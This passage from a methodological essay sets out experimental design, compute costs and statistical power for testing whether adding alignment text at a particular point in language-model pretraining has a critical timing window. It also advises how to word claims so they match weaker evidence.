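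For each branch, the researchers subtract the control's score at the same length and seed. They fit smooth curves (a line, a quadratic and a cubic) and models with breaks (a bend, a jump and a window with two edges) to four of the seeds, and check which best predicts the fifth. They do this five times, leaving out a different seed and locating the breaks again each time. Finally, they simulate data from the best smooth curve to see how often a model with breaks would win by the same margin by chance.

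### What the design costs

Branching saves nearly half the computation at a single run length. A block that starts at 90 percent requires only the last tenth of a run, because the control has already covered the rest. The ten branches take 5.5 full runs (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 + ... + 0.1) instead of ten. The control adds one more run in either case.

With both lengths and all the cooldowns, each seed takes the equivalent of 10.9 runs of 100 billion tokens (1.2 for the control, 7.5 for the branches and 2.2 for the cooldowns). Training all 22 models separately would take 26.4 runs. Five seeds take 54.5 runs.

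Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 chip-hours to train a model with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Computation grows roughly in proportion to weights times tokens, so a run of this smaller model should take about 900 chip-hours. The whole experiment would take about 49,000 chip-hours, or $98,000 at $2 an hour, which is less than two and a half times the cost of one of Tice and colleagues' runs.

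### Why fifty branches are not fifty repeats

The design produces fifty branches but only five independent repeats, because the ten branches from each seed share much of their training. Suppose half the random variance in scores comes from the shared part of a run and half from what happens after branching. The average of five branches from one control run, all with the same start point, would then have a standard error 1.7 times as large as the average of five separate runs. Treating the branches as separate runs would make the result look more certain than it is, so Truong counts all the runs that share a seed as one unit.

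The best time can also differ between seeds. In *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?*, Shen and Li (2026) trained language models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Backpropagating through the last eight passes instead of four improved the models but slowed training, so they tried using eight passes in only one quarter of the run. With one seed, the third and fourth quarters gave the largest shares of the full benefit (32 and 31 percent). With another, the first quarter did (33 percent). A study using only one of these seeds could have reported a late window or an early one, depending on the seed. Shen and Li had decided in advance to investigate further only if some quarter gave at least 40 percent of the benefit with both seeds. None did, so they stopped.

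The amount of noise can also vary with the start point. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of a small language model by about one part in 100,000 at different checkpoints and continued training on the same text. After 1,000 more steps, a model changed at step 2,000 differed from its unchanged copy on the most likely next token 27 percent of the time. A model changed at step 4,000 differed at most 1.5 percent of the time. With two other seeds, the sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500.

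At a sensitive checkpoint, almost any change could have a large effect on individual answers, even if the average loss hardly moved. Researchers can test whether an apparent window is specific to alignment by training a few branches on a block of neutral text instead of the alignment text. If sensitive stretches come at different times in different seeds, researchers also need to estimate the noise separately at each start point.

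### How large a window the design could find

The table gives the smallest effect each design would distinguish from a cubic curve 80 percent of the time, at the 5 percent significance level. It assumes that the gain from the block varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds, which is about 2.5 percentage points for a model that chooses the safer answer half the time. It also assumes one run length and noise that is equal and independent across start points.

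| True shape | Ten starts, five seeds | Ten starts, one seed | Four starts, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window: higher gain for starts from 30 to 60% | 0.13 | 0.29 | impossible |
| Jump: the gain changes between 40 and 50% and stays there | 0.22 | 0.50 | impossible |
| Bend: the slope changes at 45% | 0.24 per tenth of the run | 0.54 per tenth of the run | impossible |

These figures assume that the researchers predicted where the breaks would be. Ten start points allow 36 windows with an edge on each side. If the researchers searched through all of them, dividing the significance level by 36 to correct for the search raises the smallest detectable window from 0.13 to 0.19 with five seeds, and from 0.29 to 0.42 with one. Near 50%, 0.19 is almost 5 percentage points.

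The design is good at finding windows with steep sides but poor at finding bends. A change in slope of 0.24 per tenth of the run would add up to 1.1 by the last start point, enough to raise a model's rate of choosing the safer answer from 50 to 75 percent. A smaller bend would usually be mistaken for a smooth curve. Telling a bend from a straight line takes only about a nineteenth as many runs as telling it from a smooth curve, so a study that rejects a straight line may still be far from showing a break.

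Four start points are too few, no matter how many seeds the study uses, because a smooth cubic curve can pass through any four results. With ten start points and one seed, the calculation works only if the researchers know from other runs how noisy the results are, and any window they find might be specific to that seed.

Locating a window's edges is harder than detecting the window. Start points spaced a tenth of the run apart can locate an edge only to within a tenth of the run. Even with five seeds, chance would also misplace each edge of a window just large enough to detect (0.13) by at least one start point about one time in seven. For a window twice as high, this would happen less than one time in a hundred.

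To get a confidence interval for the window's edges, researchers can resample the five seeds with replacement, keeping all the branches of each seed together, and estimate the edges again for each draw. Five seeds allow only 126 different draws, so the interval will be rough. If the result looks promising, they can add start points around each edge and train from them with new seeds.

### How to describe weaker evidence

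Most studies will fall short of this design, and their results can still be useful if the wording matches the evidence.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| One run at each of three starts, with unequal doses | "the best of the three start times tested, with this training recipe" |
| Equal doses and several seeds at a few starts | "starting at 20 percent worked better than starting at 60 percent" |
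| Many starts, but a smooth curve predicts new runs equally well | "the benefit peaked around 30 percent and declined gradually on either side" |
| A window predicts new runs best, but its edges are uncertain | "a window somewhere between 20 and 70 percent" |
| Checkpoints of a run without an intervention | "the behaviour changed at this point in training" |

The first row fits the study by Sam and colleagues, although its abstract refers to the "optimal start time".

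*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) reports a "critical intervention window" based on three checkpoints of one run, taken before, during and after the model learned a shortcut that let it neglect the video. The researchers trained the model from each checkpoint for the same number of steps with a penalty on the shortcut. A score for the shortcut ended at 0.60 from the earliest checkpoint and about 0.74 to 0.78 from the middle one, and stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 from the latest. The equal number of steps makes this comparison fairer than many, but the score rises steadily with delay, as it would on a smooth trend, and the later models probably had more of the shortcut to unlearn. The result supports only the claim that the penalty worked best from the earliest of the three checkpoints.

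Other studies show that careful wording can be brief. Shinnick and colleagues write that early abstract training gave "the largest gains among tested single-phase schedules". Shen and Li say that one of their timing results "supports only these tested temporal allocations". *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) includes the caution that "connected points are not independent replicates" under a chart of checkpoints joined by lines.

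### When a good start time is enough

A developer who only needs a start time that works often doesn't need to distinguish a window from a trend. If a company has a fixed recipe and can choose between three start times, it should pick the one that did best, even if the evidence is noisy. If the three are really about equal, a wrong choice makes almost no difference. But the company should expect the winner to do somewhat worse next time.

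The objection is weaker if the recipe will change. Shen and Li's main comparison was between models that used eight passes and models that used four and spent the time saved on extra training. At a small budget, the four-pass models did better with all five seeds. At four times that budget, they did worse with three of the four seeds tested. The best start time could also change with the budget. A developer who knows only that starting at 20 percent worked best can't tell whether, in a run twice as long, to start after the same share of training or the same number of tokens. They could if they knew what determines when the window opens and closes.

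The possibility of a window also matters when a late start would be expensive to reverse. Suppose adding alignment text from the beginning costs $100,000 more than adding it late, and missing an early window would mean repeating $2 million of pretraining, roughly the estimate for the larger Olmo 3 model. Starting early is cheaper on average if the chance of such a window is above 5 percent, so the developer should start early even on fairly weak evidence. If an early start costs an extra $1 million, for instance because it makes the model less capable, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and a proper test becomes worth paying for.

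### Can small models stand in for large ones?

The other objection is that nobody can afford such a design for the largest models. Even at the scale of Tice and colleagues' study, 54.5 runs would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million. Researchers could use small models instead, though timing effects may change with size. Van der Wal and colleagues have shown that ten seeds per size are feasible for models with 14 to 410 million weights.

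Minder and colleagues found an early advantage on dilemmas that grew with scale, from about 4 points to 19. This result rests on very few runs, but it is a good reason not to treat the absence of an effect in a small model as evidence that large models have none.

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained image classifiers of different sizes on randomly labelled pictures before the real task. Small networks never fully recovered, but the harm almost disappeared in large ones. The researchers then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights, using more text for the larger models. At all three sizes, models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at English than models that began with English. This second comparison is weaker evidence about timing because the models that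 began with English also saw much more of it. Still, the contrast between the two experiments suggests that the lasting harm depends on a model's size relative to its training data, not on its size alone.

A small-model study should keep its ratio of tokens to weights close to the large model's, and should cover at least two sizes to see whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size. Researchers can then test a specific prediction on the large model. For example, if small models have a window from 30 to 60 percent of training, branches at 10, 40 and 80 percent are enough for a first check. With the control and a cooldown for each model, this takes compute equal to 3.1 runs per seed.

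If the effect grows with scale, the large model may also need fewer seeds. Detecting an effect of 19 points takes about 1/23 as many runs as detecting one of 4 points, if the noise stays the same. It may not, since *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that test scores varied widely between seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, even when all the models saw the same text in the same order.

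If the branch at 40 percent does not clearly beat both other branches, the prediction has failed for the large model. If it does beat them, the large model has a best time near the predicted one, but the evidence for sharp edges still comes only from the small models.
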